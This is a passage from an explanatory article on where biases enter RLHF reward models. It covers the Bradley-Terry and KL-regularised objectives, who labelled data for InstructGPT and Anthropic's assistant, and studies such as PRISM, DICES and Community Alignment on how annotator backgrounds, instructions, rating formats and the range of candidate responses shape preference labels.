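# Biases that reward models inherit from crowdsourced preference data and from their base models

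## How does a preference label become a reward, and what counts as a bias in it?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as language models that predict the next piece of text. Developers then tune them towards the answers that people prefer. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators, usually paid crowdworkers or contractors, compare pairs of answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers train the chat model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is also built from a language model, so a bias in its scores can come from the annotators or from that language model.

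RLHF is now only one part of this tuning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) places it alongside instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Checkable tasks don't require preferences, but developers still depend on them for tone and tact, which have no answer key. Lambert also describes a shift towards having other language models make the comparisons.

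### One prompt through the pipeline

In an invented example, a frightened user has missed two days of antibiotics and asks whether to take a double dose tonight. Response A warmly tells the user that many people miss doses and suggests calling a pharmacist in the morning, but it never answers the question. Response B bluntly tells the user never to double a dose and to take the next one at the usual time. We assume that B's advice is medically right.

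A base model would not reliably write either response. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name and then moves on to governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Developers therefore start with instruction tuning. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe this step for OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that contractors wrote to about 13,000 prompts.

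The instruction-tuned model then writes several responses to each new prompt, and annotators compare them. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank four to nine responses at a time for 33,000 prompts, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs. If an annotator picks A in the antibiotics case, the dataset gains a preference pair consisting of the prompt, A marked as preferred and B marked as rejected. The pair does not include the annotator's reason, which may have been A's sympathy, caution or length.

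To make the reward model, developers usually copy the instruction-tuned model, take off the final layer that outputs word probabilities and put on a layer that outputs a single number. Training then rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how rewards relate to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward for response A to the given prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards imply an even split between annotators. For each preference pair the training loss is

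loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

which is close to zero when the preferred response already scores far higher and grows when the order is wrong.

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B, and let d be the reward gap r(A) − r(B). The average loss is −0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d), and its slope is σ(d) − 0.7. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(d) = 0.7, which gives d = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This is the log odds of the preference, so it depends on how many annotators preferred A but not on how strongly they preferred it. Lambert reports that Meta added a term for the strength of each preference in Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains shrank as the models grew.

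Few real pairs get enough labels to show a split like 70%. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most of their comparisons to save money. With one label, the loss on that pair alone keeps falling as the reward gap widens, and only similar pairs with the opposite label limit the gap. The fitted gap for a pair is therefore an estimate based on similar pairs.

Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change the result of any of these formulas. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves more generally that two reward functions imply the same preferences and lead to the same best chat model if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A score of 3.2 therefore means nothing on its own. On this account, a reward model can be wrong only about the difference in reward between responses to the same prompt, and comparing its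 scores across prompts requires a further assumption.

In the last stage the chat model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of the high scorers. Developers do not maximise the reward outright. They maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the chat model in training and π₀ is its starting point, normally the instruction-tuned model. The KL divergence is the average log ratio between the probabilities that π and π₀ give to π's own responses, and β is the weight of this penalty. The penalty keeps the chat model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the chat model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The best possible chat model under this objective has an exact form:

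π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The probability of response y to prompt x is its starting probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities of all responses add up to one.

In the antibiotics case, suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A and B. With a gap of 0.85 and β = 1, the tuned model writes A seven times for every three times it writes B, which matches the split among the annotators. A smaller β makes the ratio more lopsided. If the starting model was instead nine times as likely to write B as A, the same reward and β leave B ahead by nearly four to one, because the starting model's probabilities are a factor in the tuned model's. Real training only approaches this optimum, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is too many to compute.

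The formula also lets developers skip the reward model, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies it as the key idea of direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that does this. Rearranged, the formula expresses the reward as β · log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when the rewards of two responses are subtracted. Developers can put this implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the chat model on the preference pairs. DPO does not correct the labels, so any fault in them reaches the chat model without passing through a separate reward model.

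### Where a bias can enter

Bias can enter a reward model through at least five parts of the process: the annotator pool, the instructions, the responses shown to annotators, the pooling of labels and the initial weights. The pipeline that Ouyang and colleagues openly described includes an example of nearly every one.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and selected them partly for agreement with the researchers' own labels. To check whether the reward model had merely memorised these people's tastes, they split the contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the groups in training and 69.6% of those made by the left-out group. The drop is small, but all five groups were recruited the same way, so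 the test doesn't show how well the models predict the preferences of people outside that pool.

InstructGPT's annotators were instructed to reward epistemic humility, and the model later hedged on plain questions. When asked about a cannonball fired at a pumpkin, it talked about unpredictable factors and listed several outcomes, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that annotators rewarded hedging too freely and that the reward model learned this preference, but they did not test this by changing the instruction.

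Annotators can choose only among the responses that a developer's model wrote, so they couldn't pick a response that was both kind and plain, even though it might have beaten A and B. The prompts also limit the choice. InstructGPT's prompts came mainly from OpenAI's customers, who for most of the project came from a waitlist that started with OpenAI employees.

Pooling annotators' labels can hide minority preferences. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but the reward model had to fit all of their labels with one score per response. The reward model's initial weights also carry leanings from the pretraining text, before any training on comparisons.

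A bias at one of these points may never reach the user. Annotators' opposite biases can cancel out in the fitted reward. A bias in the reward can also have little effect if the starting model almost never writes the favoured response, as the formula for π shows. Measurements of bias in labels, reward models and chat models therefore can't substitute for one another.

### Biased against what?

Calling a label biased implies a standard that it departs from. The mathematics of RLHF assumes that this standard is a hidden true reward, which annotators report with some noise, so bias would be a systematic error in their reports. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists the assumptions behind this: that preferences exist, that they can all be measured as numbers, and that a higher number means better behaviour. Some economists reject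 the premise. People have preferences about their own preferences and about other people's, and on one view a "preference" is only a convenient summary of habit, perceived duty and social norm. If that is right, there may be no true reward against which to measure a label's bias.

A label can still be good or bad for a purpose, and Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three purposes. In the first, extension, annotators stand in for the developer, who lacks the time to judge every case and may overrule them when they guess its wishes wrongly. In the second, evidence, annotators report on a fact (is this dose safe?) or on the views of a community (do people here find this offensive?). In the third, authority, annotators decide on behalf of the wider population, and their choice binds the developer because of who they are, even if the developer disagrees. Coyne doubts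 that a lone annotator ever has this authority, but a group might if it is a random or representative sample and the developer has agreed to be bound.

In the earlier example, the annotator preferred the warm response A to the blunt response B. That label is wrong as evidence about dosage, because B answered the question correctly and A did not answer it. A pharmacist could correct the label, but it would still be wrong if ten more annotators with no medical knowledge agreed with it.

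The same label may be correct if it is treated as an extension of the developer's judgement, since a company whose guidelines put reassurance and referral ahead of direct medical advice would have picked A itself. If the guidelines had asked for a direct answer first, the company could discard the label without giving any further reason. If the label is treated as an exercise of authority, whether it counts depends on who made the choice. A representative panel of patients with a real say over how such systems address them could settle the matter in favour of A, but a single contractor could not.

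How to interpret disagreement between annotators also depends on the standard. If they are tracking the developer's wishes or a fact, at least one of any two who disagree is wrong, so the 73% agreement in InstructGPT is a rough measure of quality, and removing outliers improves the data. If they are reporting a community's divided views, both may be right, and removing outliers damages the data by discarding views the labels should record, such as those of the 30% who preferred B.

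Developers seldom say which purpose they have in mind. Ouyang and colleagues came close when they wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and Coyne classifies their work as extension. He classifies Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant as evidence, because the company let crowdworkers interpret those two words and did not filter the workers by agreement. But Ouyang and colleagues' instructions for InstructGPT told annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which an annotator could read as a question about company policy, personal conviction or community standards. Coyne suggests that such wording may partly explain why annotators so often disagree. This is plausible, and he asks for experiments on how instructions shape the way annotators approach their task.

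Coyne advises choosing the standard according to the question. For medication dosage, he recommends evidence from people who know the subject; for offensiveness, evidence about community views; and for political controversy, authority. He leaves tone mostly to extension, because developers own the product and have an interest in how it sounds. The antibiotics pair mixes dosage with tone, and a single click can't record separate judgments of the two, so Coyne recommends that developers collect labels for each quality separately.

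The division between taste and medical fact is not entirely clean. If a blunt tone made frightened patients ignore correct advice, tone would be partly a question of medical fact, and the developer's taste would be a poor guide to it. Separate labels also have to be combined to train one chat model, so somebody has to decide how to weigh warmth against accuracy. Coyne concedes this and notes that the weighting raises the same choice between extension, evidence and authority again.

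## Who labels preference data, and do their backgrounds change what they prefer?

Most of the detailed public descriptions of the people who labelled data for commercial chat models date from 2020 to 2022. The labeller pools they describe were small and differed considerably, and in several, a few people did much of the labelling.

### The pools that developers described

OpenAI screened the people who applied to label data for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues had candidates rank model responses and flag sensitive text, such as toxic, sexual or political passages, and compared the results with their own labels. They also graded the answers that candidates wrote to delicate prompts. For legal reasons they could not hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates to name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive speech. The final choice was subjective,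 but the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels and a grade of 6 out of 7 on the written answers.

Of 19 OpenAI contractors who answered an anonymous survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The annotators for an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text were more likely to be White and American, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020).

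InstructGPT's screening worked against a wide range of tastes among its labelers, despite their varied nationalities. A candidate who disagreed with the researchers on four comparisons in ten would have fallen well below the cut-off, wherever they lived. Coyne expects this kind of selection to favour people who resemble a company's designers. The survey shows little sign of that, since so few respondents were American. Either nationality mattered little to these judgments, or the screening selected people in each country who already judged as OpenAI's researchers did.

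For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), Anthropic gave its most important tasks to about 30 "select" workers. Roughly half came from Upwork, a freelancing site, and half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Coyne notes that Anthropic chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and banned only a few for very poor work. It did not screen workers for agreement. A larger group from Mechanical Turk mostly did red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into harmful answers, so the harmlessness labels probably relied more on that group.

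Of the 28 select workers who answered a survey, 68% were white, 71% had a degree, and none were over 54. Among 115 workers from the larger group, 82% were white and 64% had a degree. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) compares a similar group of 324 US workers with the census. The group was 79% white, close to the population's 76%, but 66% had a college degree, twice the national share.

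Surveys like these count each person once, but a reward model learns from labels, and some people produce far more labels than others. Mechanical Turk workers made up about half of Anthropic's select group but supplied 80 to 85% of its comparisons in a typical week. They opted into more work, and Anthropic paid them by the task, which gave them a reason to keep conversations quick. In the red-teaming project, about 50 people wrote around 80% of the attacks.

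The imbalance was sharper in OpenAI's WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) hired 56 contractors, and the five most active supplied about half the data. Those five averaged about 10% each, while the others averaged about 1%. A demographic table for all 56 would be a poor guide to whose judgments the model learned from.

Thoppilan and colleagues (2022) reported in *LaMDA*, a paper on an early Google chat model, that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among their crowdworkers and that the pool might not fully reflect the model's future users.

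### What developers disclose now

Developers have published less about annotators in recent years. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documentation for six model families from five companies, including OpenAI's GPT series up to GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude up to Claude 4. Developers mostly explained what annotators did, such as comparing two responses or editing one. They gave limited detail on how they chose and trained annotators, or on how annotators' backgrounds might affect the data.

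Chalkidis also worries that companies now hide this labour by not disclosing how they collect human feedback. Coyne's 2026 discussion of OpenAI's and Anthropic's annotators still relied on the companies' 2022 papers. Those papers are a poor guide to today's pools, since the two OpenAI pools described above differed after only two years.

Some of the missing detail may reflect a real decline in human labelling, because developers increasingly have language models make the comparisons. Outsiders often can't tell from the documentation alone whether a company has hired new annotators or mostly stopped using them.

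Who labels preference data would matter little if people of different backgrounds preferred the same responses. Testing whether they do requires a dataset that links each rating to a known person, and commercial developers have rarely published one.

### PRISM: the same models, rated by people from many countries

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* in late 2023 through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. The participants were born in 75 different countries.

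Coyne distinguishes a representative pool, which matches a population's proportions, from a diverse one, which covers a wide range of people whatever their share of the population. The PRISM dataset has some of both. Kirk and colleagues matched one sample to the UK census and another to the US census on age, ethnicity and gender, though some skew remained. They also ran 33 studies in other countries, with quotas to give each world region a similar number of participants. The dataset as a whole still leans White, Western and educated.

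Each participant first completed a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a chat model. They then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something tied to their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it from participants so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which then gave two answers per turn.

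The researchers gave participants no guidelines about what makes an answer good, to observe people's own standards. They told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer so length would not sway the ratings. The project produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers.

In the opening survey, participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with fairly little spread. Their ratings varied more on whether a model should reflect their values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

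#### What people asked about

Kirk and colleagues used software to group the opening messages by meaning, which sorted 70% of them into 22 topics. They then estimated how age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth changed the chance of raising each topic, holding the type of conversation constant. About 11% of these estimates were statistically significant at the 1% level, where chance alone would produce about 1%. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Older people asked more about elections and travel. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region.

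This matters for preference data because annotators often write the prompts as well as judge the responses, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. A pool without older people would then supply fewer comparisons about elections, so the reward model would have less data to learn from when scoring answers on that topic.

Still, people from different groups often asked about the same things. Kirk and colleagues found that 84% of small clusters of very similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would predict. One cluster, on whether God exists, included seven religious and seven irreligious participants. People who asked the same question still rated the answers differently, but this doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from religion or any other group trait.

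#### Which models they preferred

Kirk and colleagues compared the models by pairing every two answers to the same opening message and counting the higher-rated answer as a win for its model. They then ranked the models with a method that gives more weight to wins over strong opponents and is related to PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages.

The models' ranking depended on where the participants were from. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's palm-2 was four places lower among US participants, the open model llama-7b was seven places lower among participants from Asia, and mistral-7b was seven places higher among those from Africa.

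These large jumps in rank may reflect small differences in preference. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, support spread fairly evenly over the ten best models. When models are that close, a modest change in ratings can move one several places, and part of any regional shift could be sampling noise.

How well a model did also varied with the topic. Zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects but not in open conversations, while claude-2 did the reverse. Kirk and colleagues balanced the three types of conversation across participants, which removes some of this effect. But participants could still choose different topics within each type, so a regional preference for a model could partly be a preference for certain topics.

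#### Who gains when one group chooses

The last experiment comes closest to a developer's decision about whom to recruit. Kirk and colleagues imagined that a panel of participants chooses one model for everyone by picking the one it rates highest on average. They drew panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the representative US sample. They also drew panels of 100 that contained only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over. For each panel's chosen model, they measured the satisfaction of the whole sample and of non-male, non-white and younger participants, using both the average rating and how often people would choose that model over the others they saw.

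Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. For the US population as a whole, a representative panel of 100 people also did better than a panel of 100 men. For any target level of average satisfaction, the representative panel was at least as likely to choose a model that met it.

For race, an all-white panel of 100 seemed to choose better for the population as a whole than a representative panel of the same size, but its choices left non-white participants worse off. The all-white panel may have done better overall because a more uniform panel gives a less noisy average, which suits most people in a mostly white population. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white panel and missed its effect on non-white participants.

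When the most popular model in the US sample appeared beside three others, participants picked it 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected if all four were equally liked, but participants still picked one of the other models more than half the time.

The panels in this experiment chose among finished models, so the results show that the choice of panel can change which model wins. They do not show how much that choice would change a model during training, because Kirk and colleagues did not train a separate reward model on each panel's ratings.

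### Ratings of offence are different from choices between answers

Much of the evidence on demographics comes from another task, in which a person reads one text and rates how offensive, toxic or unsafe it is. The DICES dataset, by Aroyo and colleagues, applies this task to conversations between people and AI systems. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) used a version in which 104 annotators, all from the United States, marked 350 conversations as safe, unsafe or unsure under detailed criteria. They gave 36,050 ratings, or about 103 per conversation, so researchers can see disagreement that a single label per item, as in most of InstructGPT's data, would hide. Because nearly everyone rated every conversation, differences between groups can't come from their having seen different material.

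Other studies have found mixed evidence that such ratings depend on who gives them. Sap and colleagues (2022) examined how toxicity ratings relate to annotators' identities and beliefs. Orlikowski and colleagues conclude from their review of this literature that effects seem strongest when a text concerns the annotator's own group, and they cite work by Goyal and colleagues (2022) on LGBTQ annotators and homophobic content. But Biester and colleagues (2022) found no relevant link with annotators' backgrounds, and Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that attitudes towards the subject mattered more than demographics when people labelled sexism.

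These results do not carry over directly to preference pairs. Suppose that on a five-point scale of offensiveness, younger annotators give response A a 2 and response B a 3, while older annotators give them a 3 and a 4. A study of single ratings would report that the older group is stricter. But if annotators were asked to choose the less offensive response, both groups would pick A. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so strictness that applies equally to both responses does not affect the labels.

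A difference in how two groups rate responses affects which response they prefer only if it is larger for one response than for the other. The pattern that Goyal and colleagues studied could affect preferences in this way. If only one of two responses contains a slur, and the people it targets rate it as much worse than others do, the groups may well choose differently. If one group just rates every response more harshly by the same amount, its preferences don't change. Studies of offensiveness may therefore overstate how much annotators' backgrounds change their choices between responses, and we can't work out by how much from single ratings alone.

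The subject matter also differs. Many preference pairs compare a clear explanation with a vague one, or a warm reply with a blunt one, as in the antibiotics example. These pairs contain nothing offensive, so a study of toxic posts has little bearing on how people choose between them.

### A group average can differ while most individuals do not fit it

Suppose 60% of younger annotators and 40% of older annotators prefer the blunt antibiotics answer, B. With a few hundred people in each group, a researcher would easily detect the gap. But someone who guessed each person's choice from their age would be right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. If the groups were the same size, age would explain 4% of the variation in choices.

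Concluding that a particular older annotator prefers A because the group does would be an ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring an individual's traits from a group average. In this example, the conclusion would be wrong for four in ten older people.

Even a trait that predicts individual choices poorly, as age does here, can determine which response gets the higher reward if the annotator pool is lopsided enough. By the log-odds formula given earlier, the best-fitting reward for B would be about 0.41 higher than for A if all the annotators were young, and lower by the same amount if they were all old. An even mix would give the two responses equal rewards.

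Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether information about an annotator helps a model predict that person's ratings. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 annotators gave about 147,000 ratings of texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3 8B to predict each annotator's rating of a given text. Like a reward model, their network had a prediction layer in place of the layer that outputs words. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or an ID number unique to that annotator, or both.

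When the test used new texts rated by annotators from the training data, information about their age, gender, race and education improved the predictions a little. The annotators' ID numbers improved them far more, and adding demographics to the IDs brought no substantial further gain.

The researchers then tested the models on people whose ratings had not appeared in training. An ID number can't help there, because the model has never seen that person's choices. Demographics brought almost no improvement over the text alone, though they should help if the model has learned how groups such as older women tend to rate texts.

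Demographics had still helped somewhat with familiar annotators. To find out why, Orlikowski and colleagues compared people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data with people who shared a common profile. The gains came mostly from the unique profiles. If only one annotator in the data is, for example, a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her. The model had used such descriptions to identify individuals and had learned very little about people who share their traits.

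The finding is limited because all the annotators were from the United States, so the study could not detect differences between countries, which are among the more striking patterns in PRISM. It also covered only four traits, which did not include politics or religion. The safety task had only 104 annotators, too few to give a model many examples of each combination of traits. A model may also fail to learn a pattern that exists, particularly a small shift in a group's average, which would seldom change the best guess about one person's rating.

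Fleisig and colleagues (2023) also reached a different result, finding that demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while ID numbers made them worse than predictions from the text alone. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that learning from identified individuals sometimes works less well, and suggest that the type of dataset or model may explain why. Their result still agrees with several others, and their check on whether demographics merely identify people is a good reason to be careful with studies that test only on annotators the model has already seen.

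If individuals differ more than demographic groups do, it is a serious concern when a few people label much of the data. Five contractors supplied half of WebGPT's data, and their individual preferences could affect the result more than the mix of ages or nationalities in the whole pool. Meeting demographic quotas would not prevent this, because a few people in a diverse pool could still supply most of the labels.

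It is unclear how serious this is for preference pairs. From an ID number, a model may partly learn how strictly that person uses the rating scale, and strictness cancels out when the same person compares two responses. The closest evidence on actual comparisons is the InstructGPT test with a left-out group of contractors, where accuracy dropped only slightly. OpenAI's screening for agreement may have kept that drop small.

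## How do instructions, rating scales and wording change which response is preferred?

The same annotator can prefer either of two responses depending on how developers design the task. Developers write the instructions, choose between a slider and a forced choice, and decide which responses to show. Each decision can bias the labels before training begins.

### What the instructions ask for

In its 2022 instructions, Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta wrote separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, and it excluded pairs in which annotators preferred the unsafe response to a safe one. Annotators for AlpacaFarm, a 2023 research project that simulated human feedback, were asked to judge by their own preferences.

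In an invented example, a user is locked out of their house and asks how to open the door without a key. Response C explains how to pick a common lock, while response D declines and suggests a locksmith. An annotator following a helpfulness guideline would probably choose C, because it answers the question. The same annotator might choose D under a safety guideline, because C would also help a burglar.

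If the annotator thinks C is unsafe but prefers it anyway, an instruction to follow their own preference produces a pair with C marked as preferred. Meta's rule removes that pair, so the remaining safety data would contain no cases in which people accepted some risk to get an answer, however common that judgment was among the annotators.

Loose wording causes a different problem, because annotators can interpret the same word differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that "helpful" could mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. In the antibiotics example, the first reading favours the blunt answer B and the second favours the warm answer A. Two annotators could therefore choose different labels even if they agree on everything that matters about the responses. Asking them again would not reveal this, because each would probably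 read the word the same way.

Developers now disclose little about annotation, so recent examples of instructions come from research datasets. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The instructions gave a question about the weather in Seattle as the example of a 0 and a request for help with trafficking children as the example of a 100. For ratings in between, people were to use their own values and judgment.

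These examples define the ends of the scale but give little help in the middle, where most of the prompts lie. Li and colleagues aimed for nearly two thirds of the prompts to be of intermediate harm. Their annotators also rated users' requests rather than a model's responses, so the ratings are not preference labels. Someone who thinks a request is dangerous may have no view on which of two refusals is better.

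Annotators may also respond to what they think the labels are for. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train a system. Some overrode their own judgment to teach the system a norm they wanted it to follow. Telling annotators that their choices will train a chatbot is therefore part of the instructions, even if the written guidelines don't mention it.

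### Sliders, choices and the order of responses

PRISM collected ratings on a slider, whereas most preference datasets record a choice between two responses. Kirk and colleagues wanted to record how strongly people preferred an answer, and they noted that ratings can be turned into rankings but not recovered from them. However, using a slider is a more demanding task, which adds noise, and the scores are harder to compare between people.

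Converting the slider positions into preference pairs discards information about how far apart the scores were. Scores of 95 and 10 produce the same label as scores of 81 and 80, unless the researcher treats close scores as ties. Kirk and colleagues used a five-point margin for ties when they ranked the models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, a 2026 analysis of how people choose between related models, reports exact ties for the top rating in 482 of 7,990 opening turns from PRISM (about 6%), where a forced choice would have produced a winner.

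A bigger worry is that people may rank responses differently in the two formats. Ghafouri and colleagues cite an experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) in which people chose one gamble but put a higher number on the other. Similarly, antibiotics answer A might score well for its kindness when people rate it alone, but they would probably notice that it doesn't answer the question when they see it next to B.

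The PRISM data can't show whether this happens with chat responses. Kirk and colleagues repeated their panel experiment using the top-rated response instead of average ratings and got qualitatively similar results, but both measures came from the same slider. A proper test would give people the same pairs in both formats, with enough time between them that they don't answer from memory.

The order of the responses matters if some annotators favour whichever they read first. Suppose 20% of annotators always click the response on the left and the rest prefer A to B 70% of the time. If the order is random, A wins 66% of the time, and the best-fitting reward gap is about 0.66, down from 0.85 without the annotators who always click left. If A is always on the left, it wins 76% of the time and the gap is about 1.15. If B is always on the left, the gap is only 0.24. Randomising the order therefore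 turns a systematic error into noise, which still weakens the learned preference.

These numbers are invented, and the size of the effect in real preference data has to be measured. Ghafouri and colleagues propose showing the same annotator a pair of responses in both orders and counting how often the choice stays the same, but they did not run this test.

### Training annotators to fit the formula

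Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to bring people's choices closer to the assumed preference model, whereas most researchers who find a gap between the two try to improve the model. Their participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving around a map. The vehicle lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal.

There are several sensible ways to compare such clips, including partial return, which adds up the points within the clip, and regret, which measures how far the driving fell short of the best possible driving. Suppose that in one clip the vehicle makes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins, for a total of −1. In another, it makes three moves straight towards the goal and finds no coins, for a total of −3. The first clip has the higher partial return, but the second has the lower regret, because the detour in the first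 adds six moves and earns only two coins, a net loss of four points.

The researchers tried three interventions while keeping the underlying rewards fixed:

- They showed participants the partial return or regret of each clip.
- They trained participants to judge by one of these measures.
- They changed only the question that participants answered.

Showing annotators numbers calculated from the true reward brought their choices close to the intended preference model, and so did training them. Showing the numbers is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate the true reward would not need annotators. Changing the question also helped, but its effects were significant only for some preference models in some settings. In a follow-up, participants had to apply their training in a new domain, and their choices no longer fit one of the models, which the researchers suspect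 was due to fatigue.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied sequential decisions rather than chat. They acknowledge that the differences between the preference models in their study mostly disappear when an annotator judges a single response to a prompt. The study is good evidence that training and wording can change the preferences people express while the rewards stay the same, but it doesn't estimate how much this happens when people compare chatbot answers.

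The idea is also difficult to apply to chat. On the map, the researchers knew the points for every move, so they could work out which choices a trained participant should make. There are no such known values for sympathy or tact. Training annotators to judge them by a common rule would probably make their labels agree more, but the agreement might just reflect the rule.

### Annotators can only choose from what they see

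Annotators can't express a preference for a kind of response they are never shown, however good their instructions are. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, the dataset will contain no comparison between the two.

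To find out how often this happens, the researchers first surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four responses to each. The researchers selected three of the responses by hand: one balanced, and one at each end of a dimension of values. The fourth was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B, an instruction-tuned model.

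The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. The researchers scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores, leaving out choices of the default answer.

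In every country, the averages clustered around the balanced position but spread widely in all directions. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 models and had another model, GPT-4o, classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular and self-expression side. They took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both.

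This 41% should not be read as the share of people whose values the models match, because some of the spread between people is noise from short questionnaires. Only about 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions, or about seven per dimension if evenly divided. Someone who picked at random among the three hand-selected responses would average 0.5 on a dimension, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The models' scores are much steadier because each model answered every prompt 20 times. Survey noise can't explain why the models all lean the same way, though, and that lean limits the choices in a preference dataset.

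Zhang and colleagues had models write sets of four responses, the usual maximum in preference collection. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a response with traditional values, and 30% contained one with survival values. Choosing words more randomly did not reliably raise these shares. When the researchers asked a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" together, the shares rose to 60% and 53%. The models could evidently write such responses but seldom did so by default.

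#### Whether the missing responses matter for training

Zhang and colleagues next tested what a chat model can learn from each of three sets of responses to PRISM's opening prompts: PRISM's original answers from 21 models, answers sampled separately from Llama 3.3 70B, and answers that Llama wrote together with an instruction to vary them. GPT-4o labelled each pair of responses by one chosen value, for example preferring the more traditional response. The researchers then trained two instruction-tuned Llama models on the labelled pairs, using methods that included DPO and reinforcement learning.

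Models fine-tuned with PRISM's original answers or the separately sampled ones beat their starting versions on the chosen value only about as often as expected by chance. Those fine-tuned with the deliberately varied answers won about 70 to 90% of the time. Asking one model to vary its answers therefore worked better than having 21 models answer independently.

A likely reason is that GPT-4o had to pick a winner even when both responses were secular. It would then have relied on slight differences in wording, and a model would learn little about religion from such labels. The same GPT-4o judge also scored the tuned models, and no human labels were involved. This isolates the effect of the available responses very well, but it assumes that annotators apply a single value to every pair, whereas real annotators also care about accuracy, length and tone.

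Zhang and colleagues used the varied sets to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. Annotators went through a training phase and explained their choices in 44% of comparisons. These explanations give researchers some way to check how annotators understood the task.

Responses that differ in values may not differ in other ways. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded how agreeable each response was in 9,432 English comparisons from Community Alignment. In 67.8% of them, the chosen and rejected responses were equally agreeable, so those labels can't show whether annotators prefer responses that agree with them.

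#### When two of the responses are nearly the same

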